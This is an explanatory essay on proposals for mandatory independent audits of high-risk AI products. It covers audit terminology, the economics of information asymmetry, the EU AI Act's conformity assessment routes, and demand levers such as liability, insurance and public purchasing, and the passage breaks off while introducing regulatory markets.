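# Mandatory independent audits of high-risk AI products and the market for AI assurance

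## What an independent AI audit is, and why a market for it may not arise unaided

An independent AI audit is an examination of an AI product, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria, by a body that neither made nor uses the product and has no stake in the result. Other fields have long had such outside checks. For example, a 1934 law requires American public companies to file audited annual accounts, as Dranove and Jin recount in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010). Most AI products face no comparable requirement. European law classes some as high-risk because of what they can do to a person's job, credit or safety, but many of these reach customers after being checked only by their makers. One proposal is to make independent audits compulsory for such products, which would protect the public and give a young profession of AI auditors steady work. The Center for Democracy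 and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, lists alternatives then in circulation, including private verification organisations that certify models and a government body that approves AI systems before release.

A CV-screening tool illustrates what an audit would have to find out. The tool scores job applications, and a recruiter may open only those with the highest scores. The vendor knows, or could find out, what data went into the tool and which tests it passed or failed. The employer sees a demonstration, an accuracy figure chosen by the vendor and, later, a shortlist. Nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have done the job, so even after years of use the employer knows little about the tool's mistakes. Applicants know even less, and their rejections may not mention software. A regulator may have the power to demand documents, but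 it needs a reason to do so, and a single rejected applicant can seldom provide one.

### Audit, evaluation, certification and accreditation

Any of these parties could arrange a check, and the usual terms classify checks by who carries them out. A vendor that tests its own tool performs a first-party check. An employer that tries the tool on last year's applications before signing the contract performs a second-party check. Someone outside the sale performs a third-party check. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the term for assessment by external individuals, but being external is easier to establish than independence. A consultancy that helped the vendor set up its compliance programme is external, but it has an obvious interest in a good result.

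*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) defines auditing as a structured process that compares the past or present behaviour of an entity, which may be a person, a unit of a company or a technical system, with relevant principles, regulations or norms. An audit requires this comparison, whereas an evaluation only tests what a system does. For example, an evaluator might run ten thousand CVs through a CV-screening tool, change only the names, and count how often the score changes. That count can serve as evidence in an audit, but the auditor must also decide whether it satisfies the requirement, and may examine things that testing the software can't reveal, such as how the vendor handles complaints.

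Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or person meets a standard, and it is often based on an audit. Accreditation concerns the assessors. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as an assessment of whether an organisation can test, inspect or certify competently, impartially and consistently. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, does this work. AI assurance is the umbrella term for all the measuring, checking and communicating used to show that an AI system meets its requirements.

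Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the vendor of the CV tool is its provider and the employer is its deployer. If audits were mandatory, the provider would normally be the auditee, the company that the auditor examines. An accreditation body would vouch for the auditor, and a regulator would enforce the audit requirement and act on bad reports. The Act as it stands does not require such an audit for recruitment software; a first-party check will be enough once its postponed high-risk rules apply. Mökander and colleagues, commenting on the first draft in 2021, wanted stronger safeguards around such internal checks.

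Actual usage is much looser than these definitions. For *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of British regulators, interviewed firms that sell AI assurance. The firms said their service has no agreed definition and ranges from light advice to an examination of the system's whole life cycle. Many also offer remedies for the weaknesses they find, which helps the client but makes it harder to call the firm an independent auditor of the repaired product.

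The research literature is no stricter. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, with each other, with their users or with other AI systems. They compared these with practice in aerospace, which requires an independent external auditor, a recognised standard and tests of the whole system wherever the risk lies in the whole system. Most of the 58 involved no independent external auditor. Nearly three quarters took an internal approach, and fewer than half used the word "auditor". Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Between them, the documents aimed to assess 33 qualities, so two "audits" of the same tool might have almost no criteria in common.

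The review covers only a narrow part of the research, and commercial practice may be better or worse than its figures suggest. Almost two thirds of the documents propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one, the searches ended in November 2024, and the review leaves out audits that look at a model in isolation. About one document in eight concerned hiring. One of those reports an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics, in which outside auditors worked with the company to obtain access and examined only one product. That may be about as independent as an auditor can be when the company is free to refuse an audit.

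### How good products can lose out

The economic case for outside checks goes back to Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a bad one, a "lemon", but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. The average quality on offer then falls, which lowers the price further. In Akerlof's extreme case, quality varies evenly between 0 and 2, owners value a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p* (up to 2), only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value that at three quarters of *p*, which is less than the price, so no car sells at any price.

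The same reasoning applies to the CV tool, illustrated here with invented figures. Twelve vendors each offer a tool. Six of the tools are good. Each is worth €100,000 a year to an employer and costs €70,000 to supply, because careful testing and representative data are expensive. The other six are bad, each worth €20,000 and costing €15,000. An employer who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, €60,000. Good vendors would lose €10,000 on every sale, so they leave, and the price drops to €20,000. Each good tool that goes unsold wastes €30,000 of possible gain. Now suppose an auditor charges €10,000 and labels the tools that pass.

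| Situation | Tools that look alike to the employer | Most the employer will pay | Cost to a good vendor | Do good vendors stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 6 good, 6 bad | €60,000 | €70,000 | No |
| Audit that passes no bad tools | 6 good | €100,000 | €80,000 | Yes |
| Audit that passes 2 of the 6 bad tools | 6 good, 2 bad | €80,000 | €80,000 | Only just |
| Audit that passes 3 of the 6 bad tools | 6 good, 3 bad | about €73,000 | €80,000 | No |

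An audit can thus repair the market without being perfect, but in this example a single extra mistake undoes the repair.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on the buyers' side of the argument. In the experiment, 330 people each made 30 judgements about whether a hotel review was genuine, a loan application deserved approval or a skin image showed cancer. For each judgement, they could rely on themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or lemons, 15%. Each right answer earned 30 coins. Some participants saw an accuracy label, which was high for all good systems and a third of the lemons. When six of the ten systems were lemons, picking a system without labels was worth 13.5 coins on average, less than the 16.5 that the researchers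 expected people to earn unaided. Picking one with a high label was worth 19.5 on average.

Participants without labels chose lemons about as often as chance would predict, and thirty rounds of feedback taught them little about how common lemons were. Labels did not change how much participants delegated, but helped them avoid lemons. Earnings per ten judgements rose by about 36 coins with three lemons in the pool and 24 with six, or roughly one more correct answer in ten. With nine lemons there was no reliable gain. So partial, imperfect information helps buyers, at least until bad products dominate. Prices were fixed and there were no real sellers, so the experiment did not test whether good vendors leave the market. The labels were also honest by design, which cannot be assumed in a real market.

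### Why sellers and certifiers do not solve the problem themselves

The CV tool fails most of the conditions under which one line of theory predicts that a good vendor will publish its test results voluntarily. In that theory, the best seller discloses to stand out, the second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Dranove and Jin note that this "unraveling" assumes that disclosure costs nothing, quality lies on a single scale, sellers know their own quality, and buyers read silence as a bad sign. But the CV tool can be both accurate and unfair, testing is costly, and a vendor that has never looked for age bias has nothing to disclose. A legal duty to publish may even make things worse, since a company that must report every finding has a reason to look for fewer. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of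 side effects. A duty to undergo an audit differs because the auditor can insist on the test.

Outside certifiers sometimes appear without any law requiring them. America's National Board of Fire Underwriters set up a bureau in 1894 that tested electrical fittings for a fee, and it grew into Underwriters Laboratories. Stahl and Strausz point out in *Certification and Market Transparency* that sellers can use certification to signal quality and buyers can use it to inspect quality. AI audits therefore need not come from legislation. But the fire insurers had a direct interest in safe wiring because they paid for fire damage, and it is not obvious who would have a similar interest in auditing a CV-screening tool.

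Some of an auditor's customers also want it to be lenient. In the example above, once employers trust the label, a pass raises the price of a bad tool from €20,000 to €100,000. Its vendor would therefore pay up to €80,000 for a lenient audit, while a good vendor can afford at most €30,000 for a strict one. Dranove and Jin describe the same incentive among garages that test car exhausts, where a reputation for easy passes can bring in business and many local authorities respond by testing the inspectors anonymously. An auditor's concern for its reputation should limit leniency, since a label that everybody gets is worthless, but this works slowly and only where someone eventually notices the failures. *Intermediaries Revisited* observes that even the most established certifiers have repeatedly faced allegations of laxity and self-dealing, most visibly the credit rating agencies in the 2008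 financial crisis. The temptation to be lenient grows when the company being audited also chooses and pays the auditor.

A more basic limit of the lemons argument is that it covers only harm to buyers. A CV tool could reject qualified applicants over fifty twice as often as younger ones and still fill every shortlist with capable people. To the employer, that tool may be worth the full €100,000. Telling the employer about the bias will not lower that price unless the employer fears a lawsuit or a scandal, or objects to the bias itself. Better information in the market is therefore not enough for harms of this sort, and the case for an audit depends on someone writing criteria on the applicants' behalf and on an authority willing to enforce them.

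### The proposal as a chain of steps

The argument for mandatory audits depends on a series of steps, each of which is plausible but can fail. A legal duty creates demand for audits, which draws firms and trained people into auditing. Their reports reveal what only the vendor knew. Vendors then fix their products or lose the right to sell them. As a result, the public gets safer products and the economy gains a new industry.

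An audit requirement will create demand only if it covers the right products and is hard to avoid. A New York City law of 2021 requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology judges that its scope was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Some demand exists without a legal requirement. The firms that the DRCF interviewed said reputation was their clients' main reason for buying their services, although they saw regulation becoming more important.

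The supply of audits may grow before their quality improves. The UK government reports that assurance firms struggle to find people who combine technical, legal and sector knowledge, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issues the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. Imperial College London found skills gaps, unclear regulatory guidance and a lack of long-term funding on the supply side of assurance for British defence and security. If the law obliges thousands of companies to buy audits before there are standards to judge them by, the cheapest audits are likely to sell best. Assurance firms told the DRCF that a law without standards gives the enforcer no baseline, and that standards lead to box-ticking unless enforceable law backs them.

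An audit's ability to produce better information depends on access to the system and on sound measures. Clients often withhold data or models, for commercial reasons or because they do not see the risk. The UK government also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause harm. Even when the information is good, people may not use it. In one version of the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants could identify the good system with certainty but still delegated only 58% of their judgements.

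The step from information to safer products looks the most doubtful, as the example of the applicant over fifty illustrates. Firms can also game disclosure. Dranove and Jin report that public report cards on hospitals may have led some providers to avoid the sickest patients, and that compulsory disclosure of one aspect of quality can lead firms to neglect the others. A vendor whose audit covers bias by sex and ethnicity might tune its tool to pass and do nothing about bias by age.

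The industrial benefit depends much less on the earlier steps going well. The European think tank interface expects robust external evaluation, backed by a clear accreditation scheme, to help a wider assurance market grow, and it may well do so. But companies that must buy an audit will buy one whether it is thorough or superficial, so growth in auditors' revenue would not by itself be evidence that products had become safer.

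## Choosing which products must be audited: what European law requires

The EU AI Act requires an outside check for only some high-risk products. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's strict requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight. For most kinds of high-risk system, the provider carries out this assessment alone, which the Act calls internal control. For the rest, the assessment involves a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that an EU member state has designated for the task. A legislator who wants independent audits must therefore decide which products count as high-risk and which of those an outsider has to examine.

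In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act's definitions and procedures and postponed its high-risk rules, so older descriptions of the Act are out of date on several points.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system intended for one of these uses is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs to a common format might be exempt, but software that scores them would not be, because the score influences who gets an interview.

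The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Before sale, it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the reasoning, but the EU has now reduced the information required in the database entry. An audit duty tied to high-risk status would have the same weakness, because a provider could avoid an audit by concluding that its product is harmless.

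Annex I lists existing EU product laws, on toys, lifts, medical devices, cars, aircraft and much else. An AI system becomes high-risk through this annex if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require the product to undergo third-party assessment because of risks to health or safety.

A safety component is a part that is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or one that would endanger people or property if it failed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate this with household heating. An AI system that optimises combustion in a gas appliance to save energy is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. A system that learns when a household likes the heating on is not, since a failure would only mean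 a cold house or a higher bill. Under the amended Article 6, functions that serve only convenience or efficiency likewise do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A steering aid whose failure would endanger people is therefore a safety component even if the carmaker describes it as a comfort feature.

The condition about third-party assessment is harder to apply. Some sector laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it follows harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that create a presumption of compliance with the law. Read literally, Article 6 would leave such products outside the high-risk category, because their makers are not required to use a notified body. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. Article 43 sets a special condition for high-risk products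 that use this option, and the condition would be pointless if no such product could be high-risk. The European Commission reaches the same conclusion in its draft, citing the preamble of the EU's new toy regulation, under which a toymaker's choice of procedure should not affect the classification. This interpretation makes the category considerably larger, with some toys and boats included even though they may never undergo outside assessment.

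### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 assigns a procedure to each kind of high-risk system. For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover every listed use except biometrics, internal control is the only procedure. According to DATUREX's *Annex VI*, a reprint of the legal text, the provider must verify that its quality management system, the internal procedures by which it develops and maintains the product, meets the Act's requirements. It must examine its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies. It must also verify that the development process and the arrangements for monitoring the product after sale are consistent with that documentation. No outsider needs to see the documentation unless an authority asks for it.

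Annex VII contains the Act's own procedure for outside assessment, which comes closest to an independent audit. A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, may test the AI system, and then monitors the quality management system. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can fall under this procedure. Even their providers may choose internal control instead if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute.

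For products under Annex I, the procedure depends on which section covers them. Section A includes toys, lifts and medical devices. Their makers follow the procedure in their sector's law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. Section B includes cars, aircraft, trains and, since the Omnibus, machinery. The Act's requirements apply to AI in these products only indirectly, through corresponding requirements that the EU is to write into each sector's law.

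Under the amended Article 43(3), putting AI into a Section A product does not automatically send the product to a notified body. If the sector's law lets a manufacturer rely on standards instead, the manufacturer keeps that choice. But the same paragraph allows the choice only to manufacturers that have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. If the others were still missing when the rules take effect, a toymaker could not meet the condition and might need a notified body after all. The two passages are hard to reconcile in that situation, and it is unclear from the text which should prevail. Once a full set of standards exists, the conflict disappears,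 and manufacturers with this choice can avoid outside assessment by applying them.

### Four products under the rules

The table applies these rules to a CV screener, a remote face-recognition system, software that reads brain scans for signs of a stroke, and a car's lane assistance.

| Product | Where the Act lists it | Who assesses it against the AI Act's requirements | From |
|---|---|---|---|
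| CV screener | Annex III, point 4 (employment) | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote face recognition | Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied standards or common specifications and chooses internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Stroke-detection software | Annex I, Section A (medical devices) | A notified body, as part of the medical-device assessment | 2 August 2028 |
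| Lane assistance | Annex I, Section B (vehicles) | Nobody under the AI Act itself; vehicle law has its own approval procedure | No date for AI requirements in vehicle law |

The provider of the CV screener can complete the whole procedure without showing the tool to anyone else. It must prepare thorough documentation, and it faces fines if an authority later finds that the tool breaks the rules.

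Face recognition gets stricter treatment, at least for now. If the rules applied today, a company selling software that picks out known faces in a stadium crowd would probably have to go to a notified body, because most of the standards that would let it assess itself do not exist. (The EU's AI Office would arrange the assessment if the company had built the software on its own general-purpose model, and a public authority replaces the notified body for systems meant for the police.) Once the standards are complete, the company can follow them and assess itself. So even in the one Annex III area where the Act provides for outside assessment, the duty could lapse without any change in the law.

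The manufacturer of the stroke software cannot avoid an outside audit this way. EU medical-device law sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and software falls into class III if it informs decisions that could lead to death or irreversible harm. A notified body must take part in assessing ordinary devices in class IIa and above, whether or not the manufacturer follows standards. The body that examines the software as a medical device will in future also examine it against the AI Act. An ordinary class I device needs no notified body, so AI in such a device is not high-risk through Annex I.

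An AI product can be classed as high-risk without needing a conformity assessment under the AI Act. The Commission's draft gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component, because a malfunction could steer the car into a collision. But cars belong to Section B, so the manufacturer owes no such assessment. Vehicle law still requires approval before sale, but nobody has to check the steering software against requirements written for AI until the EU adds them to that law. Jacobs and colleagues point out that there is no timetable for this. By contrast, when the EU moved machinery to Section B, it obliged the Commission to add AI requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

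The rules for Annex III were due to apply in August 2026 and those for Annex I a year later. The EU postponed them to the dates in the table because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. When the rules do apply, a system already on the market will stay exempt until its design changes significantly, and the sale of a single unit is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. A vendor that launches a CV screener in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without even an internal control. Frequent updates may end the exemption sooner, depending on which changes count as significant. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. If a legislator simply added an audit duty to these rules, many of the tools now in use would be exempt, so the duty would need its own transition period.

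### What product law misses about AI

The Act borrows from product law, which spares manufacturers a second assessment of the same product. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for the German accreditation body but write in their own names, examined the drawbacks of this approach by mapping which assessment procedures are open to each category of product under Section A. EU product law builds most of these procedures from standard modules lettered A to H. In module A, the manufacturer checks everything itself. In module B, a notified body examines the product's design, and in module C, which is used only with module B, the manufacturer ensures that production matches the approved design. Every module was available for some product, but the one most like the AI Act's own outside assessment, a variant called H1, was available for little besides lifts and cableways.

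Their main objection is that legislators classified products by risk before anyone expected AI in them. If a sector's law does not require a notified body for a type of product, an AI safety component in that product is not high-risk, however much the AI adds to the danger. Even according to the AI Act's own preamble, sector laws do not deal with risks specific to AI. Machinery law partly avoids this problem by requiring a notified body for machine-learning components that ensure safety functions and have "self-evolving behaviour". Most of the other laws have no comparable rule.

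Exceptions within the sector laws create further gaps. Makers of custom-made medical devices do not need a notified body, even for a device in a high-risk class, unless it is a class III implant. Custom-made software that guides a life-or-death treatment decision can therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, while an off-the-shelf program for the same decision needs a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues think that legislators did not intend this and call for an urgent correction, but the Omnibus amended Article 6 without making one. The gap may be small in practice, since custom-made devices are made for a particular patient and most medical AI is not, but personalised medicine could widen it.

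Another objection is that the borrowed procedures suit physical goods better than software. A notified body that examines one valve learns a good deal about the next thousand, but an examination is less informative when a system continues to learn after sale or when even its developers cannot fully predict its behaviour. User feedback may make such a system more biased over time, so the assessor needs to know how the provider notices and corrects such changes, and needs to reassess the system later. Under the original Act, some products could pass without any examination of the provider's quality management system. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have created the opposite gap by allowing some products to pass on the basis of the quality management system alone.

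The adopted text formally closes both gaps by applying the Annex VII provisions on the quality management system, the technical documentation and later surveillance to Section A products. But these provisions are written for a notified body, so they presumably achieve little where a manufacturer may assess itself. They also have no effect on products that the classification rules leave out.

### The case for sending more products to an outside assessor

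In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper from Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) call for mandatory third-party audits of all high-risk systems, particularly those in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. This would not need a new law. Article 43(6) empowers the Commission to extend the Annex VII procedure, or parts of it, to these systems by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Berendt and colleagues ask the German government to press for such an act. They also want audits to be repeated as systems change and the results to be recorded in a central register.

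Their evidence consists mainly of harms that outsiders uncovered. In Rotterdam, a system for detecting welfare fraud disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. The other example, a United States lawsuit over Workday's recruitment software, is weaker than they suggest, because they treat a disparate impact by race, age and disability as established. The legal commentary they cite concerns a court's conditional certification of the age claim, which lets that claim proceed as a group action but is not a finding of discrimination.

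These examples also do not match the proposed remedy. Berendt and colleagues count academics, journalists and affected communities as third parties, alongside accredited assessors, and the people who raised the alarm in such cases were largely journalists and litigants. A delegated act would bring in only notified bodies, which work mostly from the provider's documentation. The examples support the claim that internal checks miss problems, but they do not show whether a notified body would have found them. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that might gain business from the proposal.

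A better argument for wider audits is that internal control leaves the search for bias to the provider, which has little commercial reason to look. Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control happens only once, whereas Annex VII provides for later surveillance of the quality management system. Where an applicant, a pupil or a benefit claimant bears the harm and has no say in the purchase, the case for an outside check seems stronger than it is for many industrial products that already get one.

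The case for self-assessment rests partly on cost and partly on doubts about whether outside assessors would be competent. According to the Act's preamble, outside assessment of Annex III systems should be limited, at least in an initial phase, because professional certifiers' experience was in product safety and these systems pose different kinds of risk. A body that can tell whether a lift is safe may have little idea what counts as fair treatment of job applicants. Requiring its approval might delay good products and certify bad ones. Internal control still has consequences for providers, because it produces documentation that authorities can demand and use against them.

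These are reasons to delay independent audits more than reasons to keep self-assessment permanently. Assessors gain experience by assessing, and providers have hardly more practice at judging their own products for fairness. But the European Union postponed the high-risk rules partly because national conformity assessment systems were not ready in time, and a sudden audit requirement covering seven of the eight areas in Annex III would strain those systems far more than one covering biometrics alone.

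Under Article 43(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, the Commission must consider how effective internal control is at preventing or minimising risks, and whether notified bodies have adequate capacity, before it extends outside assessment. There can be little direct evidence on effectiveness before 2028, because the EU has postponed the rules and no provider has to carry out an internal control assessment until December 2027. The Commission could get evidence sooner by paying outside assessors to examine a sample of self-assessed products, such as CV screeners and credit-scoring tools, and comparing their findings with the providers' own. Such a trial would cost little compared with a general requirement for outside assessment, and would also show whether the assessors can do the work.

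### Other ways to draw the line

The AI Act mostly classifies products as high-risk by their use, which lets a provider know early on whether the rules apply to it. A vendor of recruitment software can see that employment is on the list of high-risk uses without estimating probabilities of harm. But the list treats a tool that fills three vacancies a year the same as one that ranks applicants for half the large employers in a country. It also works less well for general-purpose AI, which has no single use. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a CV screener may legally become the provider, with all the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer does not have to help with the documentation if it has clearly said that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system. An audit duty could then fall on the employer, which knows less than the developer about how the model works.

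The classes of medical devices are based on severity of harm, a criterion that directs scarce assessors to products that can kill. It would put the stroke software and lane assistance well ahead of the CV screener. But it tends to undervalue harms that are modest for each person and spread over many people. For example, the European Commission's draft guidance on safety components does not count purely financial loss as endangerment. A rejected job application seems trivial compared with a missed stroke, but a biased screener may reject the same people at one employer after another. Someone must also judge severity before the product has a track record, and a provider that rates its own product has an obvious reason to choose a low rating.

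Novelty is a less familiar criterion, although EU law already uses it in places, such as the rule on self-evolving machinery. The options for manufacturers that follow harmonised standards rest on the similar idea that a manufacturer can check its own product against what experts have agreed makes it safe, but an outsider should check it if no such agreement exists. Applied consistently, this would send the CV screener to a notified body, because its provider, like the provider of face recognition, has no harmonised standards to follow. The Act instead requires outside assessment of face recognition when standards are absent, but self-assessment of the CV screener whether or not they exist.

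The criterion has two drawbacks. Assessors are least reliable when a product is new and there are no standards to judge it by. Tests of novelty can also easily pick out the wrong feature. A model that stops learning before sale is not self-evolving, but it may be just as opaque and biased as one that keeps learning.

The more people an AI product is used on, the more people its errors can harm. When the European Union gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, it cited their reach and their potential for large societal harms. That rule only determines who supervises these systems, but a legislator could also use size to decide which systems an outsider must assess before sale. If an audit costs €10,000, that is €20 per applicant for a tool that scores 500 applicants a year, but half a cent per applicant for one that scores two million.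 A size threshold would also spare small firms and limit the number of audits that notified bodies have to carry out.

A size threshold is hard to apply before launch, when the conformity assessment has to happen, because nobody yet knows how widely the product will sell. Size could instead trigger a later audit. A provider might start with internal control and have to bring in a notified body within a year of scoring, say, its hundred-thousandth applicant. Products that can cause death or serious injury would still need an outside assessment before the first sale. The legislator would have to count all versions of a tool together, since a vendor could otherwise stay below the threshold by selling the same model under several names.

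## Creating demand: legal duties, liability, insurance and purchasing

Once a government has decided which products need an independent audit, companies still need a reason to buy one. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of AI companies, researchers and campaign groups, concludes in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* that demand for outside assurance falls well short of its value. Existing demand comes from regulation, liability or market expectations. Governments can influence all three, but the methods cover different products and put the cost on different people.

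### Why few companies buy audits voluntarily

Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that the partnership attributes the weak demand to both regulators and companies. Regulators have not made clear what they expect, while companies know little about the risks of new systems or what an outside assessor could do for them, and worry about exposing proprietary technology. The assurance firms that the DRCF interviewed added that some clients prioritise a quick launch over a review.

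A vendor of a CV-screening tool may have good business reasons not to buy an audit. It would have to pay the fee, postpone its launch and show its software to outsiders, and the audit might produce a written record of a defect that a rejected applicant could use in court. Much of the benefit would go to other people. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a study by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the British government, lists such "positive externalities" as one of four barriers, along with unequal information, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. Coordination failure could occur if employers don't ask for audited tools because hardly any exist, and vendors don't commission audits because no employer asks for them.

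*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports a contractor's survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Of these, 98% knew of risk assessments, 62% of bias audits and 35% of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British regulation. The rest look like a large pool of potential customers, but a company that is unsure what the law requires may also be unsure what to ask an auditor.

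People who work in assurance disagree about how far commercial motives could make up for this. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 specialists in auditing, evaluation, standards and training. Two saw a better-developed market in industries that are already closely regulated, such as banking and healthcare. Others expected audits to sell because audited systems work better or reassure customers. One interviewee's consulting firm asked a supplier to go through a demanding certification, which then helped the supplier win work from the firm's competitors too.

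Another interviewee cited Volvo, whose engineer designed the three-point seatbelt in 1959. Volvo waived its patent rights, other carmakers copied the belt, and governments made it compulsory only later. The example applies best to products that protect the buyer. A driver has an obvious interest in surviving a crash, but an employer has much less interest in whether a CV-screening tool treats rejected applicants fairly. Even for seatbelts, the market was not enough, and Britain made drivers wear them from 1983.

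### What a legal duty adds

A direct legal duty makes an audit a condition of selling or using the product. The vendor then weighs the audit fee against the revenue it would lose by leaving the market, rather than against the benefits of an audit. Only a duty of this kind works even when neither the vendor nor the customer cares about the harm, and only if the authorities enforce it.

Laws create demand for assurance well beyond the jurisdictions that pass them. The British assurance firms told the DRCF that they were prioritising foreign rules such as the EU AI Act, and would need to do more work before offering services for Britain's own online-safety and digital-markets regimes. Clients buy help with the rules that apply to them, which are not necessarily the rules that protect the most people.

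The timing of an audit duty matters almost as much as its scope. One specialist interviewed by Groves and colleagues in 2025 proposed mandatory annual audits from 2027, which would give the profession about two years to prepare. Annual audits would also give auditors steady work, whereas a single check before sale produces a rush before the deadline and little work afterwards. But firms will hire and train auditors in advance only if they expect the deadline to hold. The EU has delayed its rules for Annex III high-risk systems by sixteen months from August 2026, and firms that hired staff for the original date may be slower to prepare for the next one.

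### Liability and insurance

Liability law lets vendors, rather than a regulator, decide which products need an audit, but it makes harm more expensive for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor faces a 1% chance each year of having to pay €500,000 in damages, and that an audit and the repairs that follow would halve this risk. The audit would save the vendor an average of €2,500 a year, less than its €10,000 fee. If stricter liability law raised the chance of a successful claim to 5%, the saving would be €12,500, and the audit would be worth the fee.

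But if the vendor is a start-up with assets of €100,000, it cannot lose more than that, so the audit again saves it only €2,500, and the victims bear the rest of the loss. Liability also works only if victims can discover the harm and prove what caused it. A rejected applicant who does not know that software was involved will not sue. The EU's revised product-liability directive, due to apply from December 2026, treats software as a product and covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover a lost chance of a job, so the applicant would have to rely on discrimination law.

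Insurance can partly correct this. An insurer that must pay the full €500,000 saves €12,500 from the audit even if the start-up would not, and can make the audit a condition of cover. It then has the same kind of interest in testing as the American fire insurers of the 1890s. But the start-up has little reason to insure against losses that would otherwise fall on its victims, so the law may have to make insurance compulsory, as it does for motorists.

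The larger difficulty is that insurers need assurance before they can promote it. To offer an audited vendor a lower premium, an insurer must know how much audits reduce claims, and few AI products have a long record of claims. An insurer that cannot estimate a risk may exclude it from the policy. The Partnership on AI hopes for a "virtuous circle" in which audits make AI easier to insure and insurance makes audits more common. But it warns that insurance is not a ready-made way to increase demand. It expects insurance to address mainly legal liability, and insurers pay nothing for harm over which nobody can successfully sue.

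Industry bodies sound more optimistic. techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice for a meeting of the British assurance industry, describes insurers as already considering assurance when they decide on cover. The trade association gives no figures, and both its claim and the partnership's view could be true if only a few insurers do this.

### Public purchasing

A public body can require an audit in its contracts without any new legislation. If a health service refuses to consider stroke-detection software without a recent independent audit report, every supplier that wants the contract has to obtain one. BCS, the British professional body for computing, reports in *What is AI assurance?* that private buyers are expected to follow. They might also benefit without changing their own policies, since a supplier that has fixed its software for a public customer will probably sell the same version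 to everyone.

Unlike the other levers, purchasing also lets the buyer require access to the system in the contract. Some assurance firms told the DRCF that they had secured access this way when a client's AI came from another company. A public employer can also insist on criteria that protect job applicants, although nothing in the market forces it to.

Government purchasing requirements cover only what the state buys, and they depend on officials knowing what to ask for. Imperial College London found that slow procurement, a lack of funding and confusion over what assurers offer were holding back demand in British defence and security. Mistakes in these fields can be very serious and the buyer is unusually powerful, so an ordinary local authority may well struggle more.

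At a workshop in Glasgow, the Partnership on AI and Britain's National Physical Laboratory asked participants which measures looked most promising for raising demand. Pratt reports that 46% of the 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency through registers of AI uses and incident reporting. Insurance and legal protection for assured systems were less popular. The participants came from a field that would gain customers from legislation, so the result is better evidence of what the profession wants than of what works. Insurance would bring them customers too, though, which makes its lower support notable.

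### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose going further than audits by requiring AI companies to buy regulation from private regulators, which the government would license and supervise. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which develops a proposal they first made in 2019, they argue that legislatures and public agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules for AI, and that self-regulation uses that knowledge but leaves companies unaccountable.

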